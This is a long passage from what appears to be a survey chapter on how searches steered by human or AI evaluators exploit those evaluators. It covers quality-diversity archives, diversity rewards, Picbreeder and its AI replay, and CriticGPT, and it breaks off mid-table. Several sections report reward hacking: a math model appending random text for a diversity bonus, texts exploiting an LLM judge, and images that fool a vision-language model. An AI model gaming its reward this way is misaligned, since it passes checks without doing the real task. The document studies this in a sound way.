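Somebody has to decide what counts as different for images, and Kowaliw, Dorin and McCormack (2011) compared two ways of deciding in *Promoting Creative Design in Interactive Evolutionary Computation*. Their website showed 16 abstract images, painted pixel by pixel by small programs that moved across a grid. The user clicked on a favorite, and the next screen consisted mostly of its mutated or recombined offspring. One of the 16 places went to an image from a special source, and the website randomly assigned each user one of three such sources.

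The simplest source was a new random image. The second used phenotypic distance, which is the difference between two finished images, regardless of the programs that produced them. It described each image by three numbers: variation in hue, variation in saturation, and how evenly the image used the different levels of brightness. From 160 mutants, it picked the one farthest from a memory of earlier images.

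The third source used a measure that Kowaliw and colleagues call "creativity lite". It judges an image by its offspring, in these steps:

1. Generate 16 possible parents, and ten mutated children of each.
2. Take a sample of 1,200 images from the memory.
3. For each parent, look for a box in the space of the three numbers that contains none of the 1,200 images but as many of the ten children as possible.
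4. Count the children in the box, and show the user the parent with the highest count.

A parent scores 7 if seven of its ten children land together in a region that the sampled images had left empty. A parent with one unusual child among ordinary siblings scores only 1, however far that child lies from everything else, whereas phenotypic distance would favor the outlier. The measure therefore rewards parents that reliably produce something unfamiliar, whether or not anyone likes the result.

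After evolving an image for as long as they wanted, users rated the final image and the suggestions they had seen along the way. Of the 96 usable responses, 30 came from the group with random images, 41 from the group with the creativity measure and 25 from the group with phenotypic distance. Some responses were collected at a gallery in Melbourne, and about half of the users had some involvement with electronic art.

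| Average rating (1 is best, 5 is worst) | Random image | Creativity measure | Phenotypic distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final image: appealing | 2.31 | 2.10 | 2.40 |
| Final image: creative | 2.76 | 2.58 | 2.86 |
| Final image: interesting | 2.34 | 1.89 | 2.58 |
| Suggestions: appealing | 2.73 | 2.40 | 2.67 |
| Suggestions: creative | 2.77 | 2.23 | 3.13 |
| Suggestions: novel | 2.72 | 2.42 | 3.43 |

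The creativity measure had the best average on every question and did significantly better than phenotypic distance on three. None of its leads over random images was significant at the 5% level. The closest were for creative suggestions (p = 0.08) and an interesting final image (p = 0.09). The difference in the novelty of the suggestions could easily be chance (p = 0.41).

Users who got the most phenotypically different image available found their suggestions more repetitive than users who got a random one, though this difference also narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). Kowaliw and colleagues explain that maximizing distance pushes the images away from the direction the user has chosen, which undoes the user's selections.

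It is not clear how one image in 16 could have changed the ratings much. The median user saw nine or ten screens, or about 150 images, and only about ten of those came from the special source. Users rarely chose images from either measure, though they sometimes chose the random ones. An image the user didn't choose had only about a one-in-five chance of passing on its traits, through recombination with the favorite. Kowaliw and colleagues point out that the creativity measure is supposed to work through an image's descendants, but they did not trace whether it did.

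The experiment tested novelty only through users' own impressions, so it measured apparent novelty. The survey deliberately left open whether users should judge an image's creativity against the starting images, other images on the web or art in general. Nobody compared the results with existing work or asked users again later. A measure that had learned to produce images that only look unfamiliar would have passed this test.

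### An archive of cells

Both experiments so far used difference to supply people with new options. Quality-diversity search also uses it to decide what to keep. In the most common version, called MAP-Elites, the archive is a grid with a place for each kind of candidate. For pictures of a bear in a national park, one axis of the grid might be the size of the bear and the other the landscape, from rocky to green. The search then works as follows:

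1. Divide each axis into intervals, so that every combination of intervals forms a cell.
2. Pick a stored picture at random and change it slightly.
3. Score the quality of the new picture and measure its position on both axes, which determines its cell.
4. If the cell is empty, store the new picture there. If another picture occupies the cell, keep only the better one.
5. Repeat from step 2.

A mediocre picture of a small bear among rocks stays in the archive until a better one appears, even if the archive holds a hundred better pictures of large bears. The search draws parents from all the cells, so a low-scoring candidate can still lead to better ones.

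The grid needs axes, and nobody has a formula for the ways in which people find pictures interestingly different. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, learn the axes from comparisons. An evaluator sees three pictures, A, B and C, and says whether A is more like B or more like C. An existing image model describes each picture by 512 numbers, and the program learns to reduce these to two numbers, which become the picture's coordinates in the grid. If the evaluator finds A more like B, the program's error is

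L = max(0, m + D(A, B) − D(A, C)),

where D is the distance between two pictures in the grid and m is a safety margin. Suppose that m is 0.2, that A lies 0.7 from B and that it lies 0.6 from C. The error is then 0.3. Training adjusts the coordinates to bring A and B closer together and move A and C apart, until C is farther from A than B is by at least 0.2 and the error reaches zero. Nobody has to name the axes. In the bear example, size and landscape emerged from the comparisons.

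The first pictures in a search are often poor, and axes that describe their differences may not suit later ones. The program therefore relearns the axes at four points, the last halfway through the search. Ding and colleagues tested whether this helps on a simulated robot arm, where the correct axes are known and a program could answer as a perfect evaluator would. They added up the quality of everything the search found across the cells of the true grid. The total was 72.5 when the program relearned the axes, 54.5 when it learned them only at the beginning, and 74.8 when it had the correct axes from the start.

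Relearning the axes still worked better than learning them only once when the researchers reversed 20% of the answers. But those errors were random. If all evaluators ignored the same important difference, the axes would leave it out too.

### Who judged the pictures

For pictures, the answers that steered the search came from a model named DreamSim, not from people. Other researchers had trained it on the NIGHTS dataset, about 20,000 sets of three images that people had compared. DreamSim supplied 10,000 judgments per search, which would have been expensive to collect from people. The quality score came from CLIP, a model that estimates how well a picture matches its text prompt.

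Ding and colleagues compared their 400-cell archive with a simpler method that generated 2,000 random pictures and kept the 400 with the highest quality scores. Both methods used the image generator Stable Diffusion. The researchers measured the variety of the results with DreamSim, which favors the archive because the search had also used DreamSim's judgments to organize it. People who didn't know which method had produced which pictures provided a better check. For each of 100 prompts, 50 people recruited online compared a grid of 16 pictures from each method. For another 100 prompts, which asked for two objects such as "a brown car and a red clock", 50 people judged which of two grids of nine was more accurate.

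| | Highest-scoring pictures | Archive of cells |
|---|---|---|
| Match with the prompt (CLIP) | 67.6 | 68.5 |
| Average difference between pictures (DreamSim) | 0.405 | 0.517 |
| People who found this set more varied | 24.8% | 66.7% |
| People who preferred this set | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| People who found this set more accurate | 40.6% | 52.8% |

The remaining people could not decide. The study confirms that people could see the variety that DreamSim measured. But each comparison paid one cent, so most participants probably gave a first impression of the 32 pictures. The question about accuracy comes closest to testing substance, since a person can check whether the clock is red. The archive's lead was smaller on that question, and a varied set has an advantage anyway if one correct picture out of nine is enough to sway the answer.

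Nothing in the results suggests that the archive's variety made its pictures worse. The results also do not show that the archive reduced exploitation, because Ding and colleagues did not check whether it contained fewer pictures that CLIP scored highly but people rated poorly.

### What a single trick can take over

In a search that keeps only the highest-scoring images, a trick that exploits the evaluator can take over the whole population. If the evaluator favors garish sunsets, the next generation descends from them. In an archive with 400 cells for different kinds of image, garish sunsets can win only their own cells, and the other cells still supply most of the parents.

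How much forcing variety helps depends on whether the trick is limited to one kind of candidate. In the earlier model, a candidate's score is the sum of its quality and its appeal. Here there are 100 candidates, and appeal varies twice as much as quality (σ = 2). One search sorts the candidates into 20 cells of five and keeps the highest scorer in each. The other keeps the 20 highest scorers overall, so both keep the same number. The table gives the approximate chance that each search keeps the highest-quality candidate.

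| How appeal varies | 20 highest scores | Best score in each of 20 cells |
|---|---|---|
| Only between cells | 60% | 100% |
| Equally within and between cells | 60% | 54% |

If all candidates in a cell have the same appeal, appeal can't affect which one wins, so the best candidate always wins the cell's place. If appeal also varies within cells, sorting by kind offers no protection, because each cell's winner still beats its rivals mostly on appeal. The archive then does slightly worse than the plain search, because it reserves places for cells that contain nothing good.

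This suggests using a suspected surface feature as an axis. In an archive of answers with length as one axis, long answers compete only with long answers, so nobody has to estimate how many votes a given amount of extra length is worth. The voting sites found that hard to do with a single weight. This only protects against features that someone has thought of. A person or program must also still choose among the cells at the end, and if that choice depends on the same scores, the longest answer may still win.

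Tricks can also spread from one cell to another, because the search makes new candidates by changing old ones. It may turn a garish sunset into a garish mountain, and if the evaluator likes garish colors in every subject, the new picture will win the mountain cell too. Polish, confidence and flattery suit almost any subject, so candidates that use them can win many cells in an archive sorted by subject.

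### A trick in every cell

In *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023), a language model wrote short texts, such as stories about a spy and a politician, and another model judged both their quality and their place on an axis, for example from romance to horror. The archive had 20 cells along each single axis. Six people, drawn from the researchers and their colleagues, rated samples without knowing which method had produced them.

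By the model's scores, the archive did significantly better than every simpler method on opinions and stories. The difference was much smaller when people rated the texts. On a measure that combines quality with variety, the archive scored 0.772 and the simplest method, which repeatedly used the same three example texts as a prompt, scored 0.767. People rated the quality of the archive's texts slightly lower, at 3.90 out of 5 against 4.13. The model's scores tracked human ratings over most of their range, but not among texts with nearly perfect scores (above 0.995). The researchers suspect that some texts exploited the model through phrasings that raised its scores but not people's ratings.

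The problem got worse in another version of the experiment, which used a cruder evaluator. A program scored each text by how closely its meaning, expressed as a list of numbers, matched the phrase "An opinion piece about eating vegetables and plant-based foods". The highest-scoring texts came to resemble the phrase itself. People rated samples from four variants of this search at between 1.3 and 2.3 out of 5, and each variant did better when the language model scored the texts instead. Each variant is represented by only five texts, but the exploitation is clear enough. The archive sorted texts by sentiment, and texts that resembled the phrase scored highly at both the positive and negative ends of the scale.

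The axes can also distort a search. When the researchers sorted stories by whether the spy or the politician was the hero, many stories focused on the hero and neglected how the two characters interact. Writers would care about that interaction, but it was not an axis, and the quality score evidently did not make up for the omission.

### Paying for difference

Many recent projects train a language model to give varied answers by making variety part of its reward, because training for approval alone tends to make answers more alike. But difference is often easy to produce, and rewarding it gives the search something new to exploit.

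*Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) describes a model trained to solve school mathematics problems. It earned one reward for a correct final answer and another for differing from its other attempts, and it learned to give the correct answer and then add random text. When the researchers scaled the second reward by how closely the response related to the question, the model added random text superficially related to the question. It stopped doing this when a reward model scored the whole response instead of just the final answer, though a search can exploit a reward model in other ways.

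How the two rewards are combined can affect which answer scores higher. Suppose a nonsensical answer has a quality of 0.05 and a difference of 1, while a good but familiar answer has a quality of 0.8 and a difference of 0.2. Adding the two numbers puts the nonsense ahead, at 1.05 to 1.00, but multiplying them puts the good answer ahead, at 0.16 to 0.05. *GARDO* (2025), a method for training image generators, multiplies for a related reason, to keep either reward from dominating the other, and strengthens the reward only for pictures that are both good and unusual. But multiplying can't help if the quality score misses the fault, as when a correct answer followed by random text gets full marks for both quality and difference.

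Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, also multiply quality by difference. To measure difference, they trained a classifier on human judgments of whether two answers say essentially the same thing. An answer's difference score is the share of the other answers to the same prompt that the classifier labels as distinct from it. Four jokes about a programming "bug" that rely on the same double meaning therefore count as one joke, even if they are worded differently.

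| Llama-3.1-8B | Distinct answers | Win rate on AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.28 | 31.9% |
| Trained for quality only | 2.08 | 48.7% |
| Trained for quality and difference | 5.49 | 55.2% |

On these figures, adding variety improved quality. But a language model, GPT-4o, judged the quality, and the benchmark that counted distinct answers uses a classifier trained on the same human judgments as the classifier in the reward. No people rated the results, so we don't know whether they would have noticed the improvement.

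One of its examples gives some reason for doubt. A user asks for the first website to check for a leather wallet, and wants one suggestion without the reasoning. Before training, a larger Llama model answered "Amazon" all four times. Afterwards, it suggested Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again, each time with several lines praising the shop's photographs, materials or warranty. Li and colleagues count the two different explanations for Bellroy as a further gain in variety, although the user had asked for no explanation. The new suggestions may well be more useful than "Amazon", but the answers also became longer and more persuasive, which is how a search would exploit an evaluator who likes detail.

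Another common precaution is to remove the strangest candidates before selecting for variety. *DIVE* (2025) adopted this step after finding that choosing the most varied answers as training examples could make a model less accurate, probably because many of the most unusual answers were bad. The filter makes sense for problems with known solutions, but in a search for new ideas it would remove unprecedented good answers along with bad ones, since both lie far from the rest.

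A search can also use a language model to check whether a candidate is new enough to keep. *QD-Rec* (2026) builds an archive of recommendations this way. The archive kept growing throughout the search, but the average difference between its entries hardly changed after about the first 100 evaluations. According to the paper, this is probably because the model compares each candidate only with its nearest neighbors, so it admits many that differ from those neighbors but lie within the area the archive already covers. Someone tracking only the number of entries would have thought the search was still reaching new territory long after it had stopped.

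### Variety that people notice

Recent studies with human evaluators mostly confirm that people can see the variety these methods produce. In *It's Never Too Late* (2026), participants compared two grids of four images and picked the more varied one. The method that optimizes for variety had the highest win rate with all three image generators tested. Participants who tested *ControlGUI* (2025), a tool for designing screen layouts, rated its variety at 4.59 out of 7, compared with 3.56 when they could only type a prompt. They said it gave them ideas, and they appreciated the variety even when the designs were imperfect.

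That last finding has two possible explanations. People may be right to value imperfect designs because they can be useful starting points. Or variety may itself be a surface feature, though of the whole set rather than any single candidate, so that people like a varied set of weak designs more than a few good ones that look alike. Asking people which set is more varied can't distinguish between these explanations, but a follow-up study could, by checking which designs people finished and used.

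Variety also helps a search serve people with different preferences, whether or not the variety itself impresses them. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected many ratings for each of several answers to open-ended questions, and people often disagreed about which answer was better. A search that keeps only one winner discards answers that many people would have preferred, and if the candidates are all alike, the ratings can't show that those people wanted something else.

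Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, measured how serious this is. They surveyed 15,000 people in five countries, who chose among answers that expressed different values, such as religious or secular comfort for someone struggling with a loss. People's choices varied widely within every country, while the English answers of 21 language models nearly all leaned the same way. When a model wrote four answers independently, at least one expressed traditional values for only 15% of prompts, and at least one emphasized economic and physical security for 30%. When the researchers asked the model to write all four answers together and make them represent diverse values, these figures rose to 60% and 53%. Models trained on choices from such varied sets learned each of the tested values better, and a single model with this instruction provided more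 useful sets than independent answers from all 21.

Zhang and colleagues' argument also applies to exploitation, though they did not study it. People can reject a trick only if the set includes an answer without it. When all four answers flatter the user, every choice rewards flattery, and collecting more such choices does not help. Asking for answers with different values does not guarantee that any will avoid flattery, since a religious answer and a secular one can both flatter. Developers who suspect a particular trick could ask for at least one answer in each set that avoids it, and record how often people choose that answer.

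## Many evaluators instead of one: Picbreeder and its replay with AI models

Using many evaluators can limit the influence of any one person's weaknesses, because a trick that works on one person may fail on another. Someone who loves garish sunsets will keep breeding them, but a stranger who takes over the search will probably follow some other interest. There are three common ways to use many evaluators. With rotation, one person judges for a while and then hands over to another. With averaging, several people judge the same candidates and the search uses their mean score. With an any-one rule, the search keeps a candidate if at least one evaluator wants it.

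### How Picbreeder passed images on

Picbreeder, the site where users bred the skull and the car, used all three rules for different purposes. A user could start from random images or continue from any image that someone else had published. Secretan and colleagues call the second option branching. Branching made a copy, so the original stayed on the site and other people could breed different images from it.

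So the evaluator changed within a line of descent. The archive admitted images by the any-one rule, since users could publish whatever they liked and the site kept it all. The site averaged users' ratings only to choose which images to promote. Its front page also showed eight random images on every visit, which gave unpopular ones a chance to be seen.

Branching let a lineage continue after any one person lost patience with it. Users evolved an image for an average of 20 generations before publishing it, but the average published image had 151 generations behind it, including those of its ancestors. About 88% of published images descended from another published image.

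The average image had nearly ten published ancestors, but fewer than ten people may have shaped it, because one user could publish several images in a row. The ten most active users, about 2% of those registered, published over half of the top-rated images, and the median active user influenced nobody else. Users also chose which images to branch, so a person who liked insects could look for insects. The next evaluator in a lineage therefore probably shared more of the previous one's taste than a randomly assigned person would have.

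Images with a long ancestry hardly earned higher ratings, as the correlation between an image's total generations and its average rating was only 0.088. This suggests that lineages didn't steadily accumulate appeal, possibly because successive users selected for different things. But it also suggests that long lineages didn't gain much quality, as far as ratings can measure it.

### Two attempts at averaging

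Secretan and colleagues contrast Picbreeder with the Living Image Project, an earlier website where visitors voted for their favorites in a shared set of images. After 300 votes, the program bred the next generation. In 14 months, 8,346 votes produced 25 generations, only slightly more than a Picbreeder user completed in an average session. The voters also had no way to agree on a direction, which made it hard to breed anything recognizable.

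Hall and Yaman (2024), in *Collaborative Interactive Evolution of Art in the Latent Space*, used a fixed panel of five people, who rated 15 computer-generated paintings from 1 to 10 in each of 25 generations. The program bred new paintings from those with high average scores. Afterwards, 31 other people compared ten of the best results with random paintings from the same generator, and preferred the evolved ones 60% of the time. A second search used scores from a program that predicts aesthetic ratings. Those scores rose too, but people preferred the resulting paintings to random ones only 49% of the time.

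Testing the results on outsiders was a good choice because it excludes whatever appealed only to the original five. The remaining advantage is modest for 1,875 ratings and comes from a single run. The panel often disagreed, and its scores for one painting ranged from 1 to 10.

The panel may also have come to prefer paintings unlike those it had bred. When two paintings were too similar, the program replaced one with a new random painting, which it first optimized using the automatic score. That optimization made no difference to people in a separate test, yet 14 of the 17 new paintings scored above the average for their generation. Either 25 generations of breeding had improved the other paintings very little, or the panel favored anything different.

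### Shared and individual appeal

The earlier score q + a describes a single evaluator. For several evaluators, we can split appeal into a shared part s, which sways everyone equally, and an individual part u, which differs from person to person. Evaluator j then gives a candidate the score q + s + u_j. Let quality have a variance of 1 as before, shared appeal 1 and individual appeal 3, all independent. Total appeal then has a variance of 4, as in the earlier case of σ = 2, where the winner of 100 candidates had an expected quality of 1.12.

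Averaging n evaluators leaves q and s as they are and divides the variance of the individual part by n. The winner's expected quality becomes

2.51 / √(2 + 3/n).

| Evaluators averaged | Winner's quality | Winner's shared appeal | Quality's share of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.12 | 1.12 | 20% |
| 3 | 1.45 | 1.45 | 33% |
| 10 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 43% |
| 100 | 1.76 | 1.76 | 49% |
| No limit | 1.77 | 1.77 | 50% |

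Ten evaluators provide most of the possible improvement, and adding more can never raise the winner's quality above 1.77. Averaging also strengthens selection for shared appeal exactly as much as for quality. A trick that works on everybody therefore helps a candidate more when a panel judges than when one person does, because one person's private tastes partly mask its effect.

Rotation matters only over several rounds. In the earlier example, a search kept the best of 15 children in every round, and children differed from their parent by 0.1 in quality and 0.3 in appeal. If we divide the variance of appeal between shared and individual parts in the same proportion of 1 to 3, 20 rounds give these results:

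| Who judges | Verdicts used | Quality gained | Shared appeal gained | Individual appeal to the last judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person throughout | 20 | 1.1 | 2.5 | 7.4 |
| A new person each round | 20 | 1.1 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| The average of the same ten people | 200 | 1.8 | 3.9 | 1.2 |

Rotating evaluators doesn't find better candidates than using a single evaluator, because each choice still depends on one person's taste. But it stops appeal to any one evaluator from building up. The last of the 20 evaluators scores the result 4.0, while a person who had judged throughout would score a result of the same quality 11.0.

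Averaging improves quality more per round, but it uses ten times as many verdicts. With rotation, 200 verdicts would allow 200 rounds and raise quality by about 11, as long as there was still room to improve. Using too many verdicts per round is roughly what went wrong with the Living Image Project, which used 300 votes for each step. Averaging makes more sense when producing each new round of candidates takes a lot of resources and judging them takes few.

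In all three rows, shared appeal grows 2.25 times as fast as quality, and neither rotation nor averaging changes that ratio. Only evaluators with different weaknesses, or a safeguard that acts on the weakness itself, can change it.

### What only a few people recognize

The model so far assumes that everyone sees a candidate's quality equally well, which makes averaging look better than it is. Suppose nine evaluators give a strange design 3 out of 10 and one, who sees what it could lead to, gives it 9. The strange design averages 3.6 and loses to a dull design that everyone gives 5. If the search instead keeps any design with at least one score of 8 or more, it keeps the strange design and drops the dull one.

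The any-one rule also lets in everything that a single person approves by mistake. Imagine a search that produces 1,000 candidates, of which ten are valuable but unusual. Each of ten evaluators has a 20% chance of recognizing any one of these, and a 5% chance of wrongly approving any one of the 990 worthless candidates. If they judge independently, the search will on average keep the following:

| Approvals needed | Valuable candidates kept | Worthless candidates kept |
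|---|---|---|
| One, from a single evaluator | 2.0 | 50 |
| Any one of ten | 8.9 | 397 |
| Any two of ten | 6.2 | 85 |
| Any three of ten | 3.2 | 11 |
| A majority of ten | 0.06 | fewer than 0.01 |

A majority vote removes almost all the junk, but also almost everything of value. Requiring two approvals is an attractive compromise with these invented numbers, but it would lose any image that only one person wanted to continue.

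How much junk is acceptable in a search depends on what is done with the results. On Picbreeder, a dull image took up some storage and occasionally a moment of someone's time. At the Stanford study's price of about $2,850 each, carrying out 397 worthless research ideas would cost over $1.1 million. The any-one rule is therefore better for deciding what to keep in an archive than what to spend money on.

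This rule is also easier to exploit. If one evaluator in ten approves anything with a chart in it, a search can get every candidate into the archive by adding a chart. If the ten scores were averaged instead, the chart would raise the average by only a tenth of what it adds to that evaluator's score. A trick that works on all ten evaluators succeeds under any of these rules.

### Replacing the users with a model

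Nobody can rerun Picbreeder's history with fewer or more varied users. As a substitute, Sam Earle and colleagues rebuilt the site and replaced its users with a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text. They described this work in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, published in May 2026.

The model starts each session by looking at 100 images from the archive: 20 each from the top-rated, best new, most branched and latest images, and 20 chosen at random. It branches one of them or starts from random images. It then chooses parents from 15 images in each generation, and after 20 generations it publishes one image with a title. Earle and colleagues had first let the model decide when to publish, but it published almost immediately.

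After every five publications, a fresh copy of the model, with no memory of any session, rates a sample of the archive's images on a scale of 1 to 5. These ratings determine which images later sessions see as top-rated.

Most experiments used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each run lasted 2,000 sessions, and the team repeated every setting six times. For comparison, it had records of 9,758 images that people had published on the original site.

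To measure visual coverage, a program describes each image by a list of numbers, so that similar images lie close together. It picks 100 images that are far apart and finds the smallest radius at which circles around them contain the whole archive. A larger radius means a more varied archive. Semantic coverage applies the same calculation to Gemini's one-sentence captions of the images. A third measure, semantic recall, estimates for each of 1,824 kinds of object how closely the best match in the archive resembles it.

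### Ten tastes and a thousand

To imitate a varied public, the researchers had another model write 1,000 personality traits, such as "You act like a bored teenager trying to break the system boundaries." For each session, they drew one trait at random from a pool of 10, 100 or 1,000 and added it to the model's instructions.

| Who chose the images | Semantic recall | Visual coverage | Semantic coverage |
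|---|---|---|---|
| Random choices throughout | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 |
| Model without personalities | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 |
| Model with 10 personalities | 0.086 | 0.605 | 0.698 |
| Model with 100 personalities | 0.089 | 0.659 | 0.710 |
| Model with 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 |
| People | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 |

Without personalities, the model's coverage was barely higher than that of random choices, though its images were more recognizable. With 1,000 personalities, it closed about three quarters of the gap in visual coverage between random choices and people. Its small lead over people in semantic coverage is well within the margin of error. There is only one human archive, so we don't know how much these figures would vary between groups of users.

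Using ten personalities did not help. One of them, which was looking for the red of terracotta clay, filled part of the archive with nearly identical red squares. Over 2,000 sessions, each of the ten gets about 200, and if all are equally represented, about ten of the 100 images on display are its own earlier work, so it can keep returning to them. With 1,000 personalities, each gets about two sessions and will rarely see its own work, so it has to continue from an image that suited a different taste. Having several evaluators is evidently not enough if each can keep working on its own lineage.

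With the largest pool, 10 to 20% of the images in the archives were fine-grained, mostly gray patterns that the researchers could not interpret and that rarely appeared in other settings. They liken the patterns to adversarial attacks, inputs that cause a model to detect something that isn't there. *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* (2026), a separate web article by Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, compares them to "fooling" images, which people cannot recognize but a model labels with high confidence.

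In an archive of 2,000 images, that makes 200 to 400 patterns. Coverage depends on about 100 images that lie far apart, so the patterns could account for much of the increase. Semantic coverage is especially easy to inflate this way, because a model may describe a meaningless texture as almost anything. Earle and colleagues suggest having a model caption each image several times, since the captions should agree only if the image shows something recognizable, such as a fish. They did not recalculate coverage without the patterns. The recall figures show that recognizable images had not disappeared, but we can't tell how much of the added variety a person would notice.

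Some personalities had tastes that favored noise, including one that liked "the aesthetic of bad analog TV reception". An any-one rule admits such images by design. But the researchers think it more likely that many personalities shaped each pattern in turn until it suited them all. If so, rotating the evaluators selected for images that exploit a weakness they share, because those images are the most likely to survive a series of different evaluators.

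### Random choices and longer memory

Random choices can also keep a search from following a single taste. When a random choice replaced the model's in a quarter of the selection steps, visual coverage rose from 0.614 to 0.638 and semantic coverage from 0.696 to 0.717. These gains were about half as large as those from using 1,000 personalities, but they came without the many gray patterns or any loss of recognizable images. When half or more of the choices were random, the images became less recognizable.

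Memory had a less regular effect. In the standard setting, the model saw the current screen and the previous one. Without the previous screen, it often published near-copies of the same image, and visual coverage fell to 0.527. With ten previous screens, coverage fell further, to 0.512. With the whole session in view, coverage recovered to 0.595, but the researchers also told the model to explain how its image differed from others in the archive, so the longer memory may not have caused the recovery.

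Many of the archives made with ten screens of memory filled up with soda-can lids. *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* shows the top-rated list from one such run, in which every image is a lid seen from above with an average rating of 5.00. The raters had no memory of the sessions and worked separately, but they agreed because they were copies of the same model, so averaging more of them could not have exposed the problem.

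### What AI evaluators can tell us about people

The replay lets researchers test causes that they can't isolate on a real website. Earle and colleagues changed only the number of tastes and repeated the history six times, at about a dollar per image in the runs with the longest memory. They attribute the failure of ten personalities mainly to what the site displays, so their explanation could apply to people too. A small community whose members always see their own work on the front page may get stuck in the same way.

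The comparison with people is less secure because the model was instructed to evolve images that "resemble familiar real-world objects", while Picbreeder's users could choose images for any reason. Sakana AI's *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* (2026), an announcement by the company that employs several of the researchers, nevertheless states that there was no explicit definition of progress.

This may explain part of the difference in how people and models explored. People reached one car by way of a face, an eye and a frog, while a model reached its car through images it titled "Chrome Bird", "Driver's Seat", "Dashboard View" and "Vintage Hood Ornament". Sakana AI concludes that people make larger conceptual leaps. That may be true, but a person told to make familiar objects might also have stayed closer to cars.

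A thousand prompts also don't make a thousand independent evaluators, and even different models share many errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine language models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The errors of any two models had an average correlation of 0.391. A standard formula converts the correlation φ between k judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

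effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)·φ).

For the nine models, this gives 2.2 votes, and adding more models of the same kind could not raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, whereas nine independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one question. In the model of shared and individual appeal above, the correlation is 0.25, so ten evaluators count as 3.1 and the limit is four.

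Across three sets of such questions, Kohli's figures for people range from 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, which suggests that people's errors overlap less. However, the study treats the majority answer of 100 people as correct, so it can't detect mistakes that most people make. A search steered by people could exploit those mistakes.

A model can also agree with a person overall but disagree about the candidates that matter most. For *Evolving to the Aesthetics of a Vision-Language Model*, Krol and McCormack (2026) had an artist and a small vision-language model each rank 100 abstract line drawings by comparing them in pairs. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.80, but their top fives had no drawing in common and their top tens shared only one, the number expected by chance. The model could tell structured drawings from messy ones but could not tell the artist's favorites from other good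 drawings.

A search keeps only the top-ranked drawings, which is where the artist and the model disagreed. When the artist used the model to steer a search, the drawings often became too dark and dense after several generations, even when the instructions warned against this. The study involved only one artist, who might not have picked the same top five twice. Still, a high overall correlation is not enough to show that a model can replace a person in a search.

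### A new inspector finds more

Restaurant inspections in Florida provide field evidence about rotation among people. *A Tale of Repetition* (Jin and Lee, 2018) found that inspectors differed in how strict they were and paid more attention on their first visit to a restaurant than on later ones. After adjusting for strictness, a new inspector reported 13 to 18% more violations than the previous inspector had on the second visit.

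The score model left out this benefit because it assumed that evaluators' weaknesses stay the same. If people overlook more as they become familiar with something, rotation can make each verdict more accurate and also keep individual appeal from building up. Jin and Lee's simulations also suggest that rotation affects how well inspections work. But the study did not involve generative search, and reporting more violations is not quite the same as judging better.

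Judging novelty also requires knowing what already exists, whereas a restaurant inspector can find known faults on a first visit. A newcomer to Picbreeder might think an image is original when the site has held dozens like it for years, much as the model without memory kept publishing near-copies. A site that rotates its evaluators could show them the archived images most similar to a new one before they decide whether to keep it.

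## Giving evaluators a list of flaws: CriticGPT and a grant review experiment

Critique assistance gives evaluators a written list of a candidate's possible flaws, usually from a language model, before they judge it. Like showing people similar earlier images, this tells them something they would otherwise miss. It might have helped the people in Wen and colleagues' experiment who approved faulty programs after giving up on reading them.

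The first large test on real tasks came from OpenAI, where McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024) trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to review programs that ChatGPT had written. One program was supposed to open files only from the folder "/safedir", so it checked whether a file's address began with those characters. CriticGPT pointed out that someone could get around this check with another folder whose name starts the same way, such as "/safedir2". It also made two less useful comments, which McAleese and colleagues acknowledge overstated minor issues.

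### Planting bugs to train a critic

A critic needs training too, and asking people which critique they prefer brings back the original problem. People may be unable to check an obscure complaint, may not notice what a critique has missed, and may respond to its style. The team therefore had contractors plant bugs whose location they knew:

1. A contractor edits a program written by ChatGPT to introduce a subtle bug, and describes the bug as if reporting it in a code review.
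2. The contractor checks that an existing critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts.
3. The contractor rates three critiques by models and one based on the contractor's own description. The ratings cover whether each critique found the planted bug, missed other serious problems, or included nitpicks or invented problems, as well as its overall quality.
4. A reward model learns to predict the overall ratings, and PPO trains the critic to earn high ones.

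This training is also a search steered by people, so it could produce critiques that merely sound expert. The planted bug makes that harder because the rater knows one thing a good critique must mention. Raters agreed much more often about whether a critique had found the planted bug than about whether it was comprehensive or contained nitpicks. Critics trained only on unaltered programs did far worse in automated tests. A rough extrapolation suggests that a model without the critique training would need about 30 times as much computing in its initial training to match the trained critic at finding planted bugs.

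### More flaws found, more flaws invented

A longer critique is more likely to mention the real bug, but also more likely to contain an invented one. McAleese and colleagues control this trade-off with a search over critiques. The program makes the critic quote a passage of the code and comment on it, and generates four versions. It keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, makes the critic add another quoted passage to each, and again generates four versions of each. After four rounds it has 28 critiques, and it picks the one with the highest value of

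reward + λ · (number of quoted passages).

Suppose one critique has two comments and a reward of 1.0, and another has five comments and a reward of 0.4. With λ = 0.1, the short critique scores 1.2 and the long one 0.9. With λ = 0.3, the short critique scores 1.6 and the long one 1.9. Raising λ therefore favors longer critiques, which show evaluators more real faults but also more false alarms. The standard version of CriticGPT made four comments on average.

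Nobody knows which λ would be best for training a code-writing model. To find out, OpenAI would have to collect a separate set of human verdicts for each value of λ and train a model on each set, which McAleese and colleagues considered too expensive.

### People, the critic and both together

The people in the comparison came from the pool of contractors who help train ChatGPT. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and took around 50 minutes to review each program. Some started from an empty page, and others from CriticGPT's comments, which they could keep, edit, delete or add to. Other contractors then compared the critiques without knowing who had written them. These are the results for bugs that ChatGPT had made itself and that an earlier reviewer had noticed:

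| | People alone | CriticGPT alone | People with CriticGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
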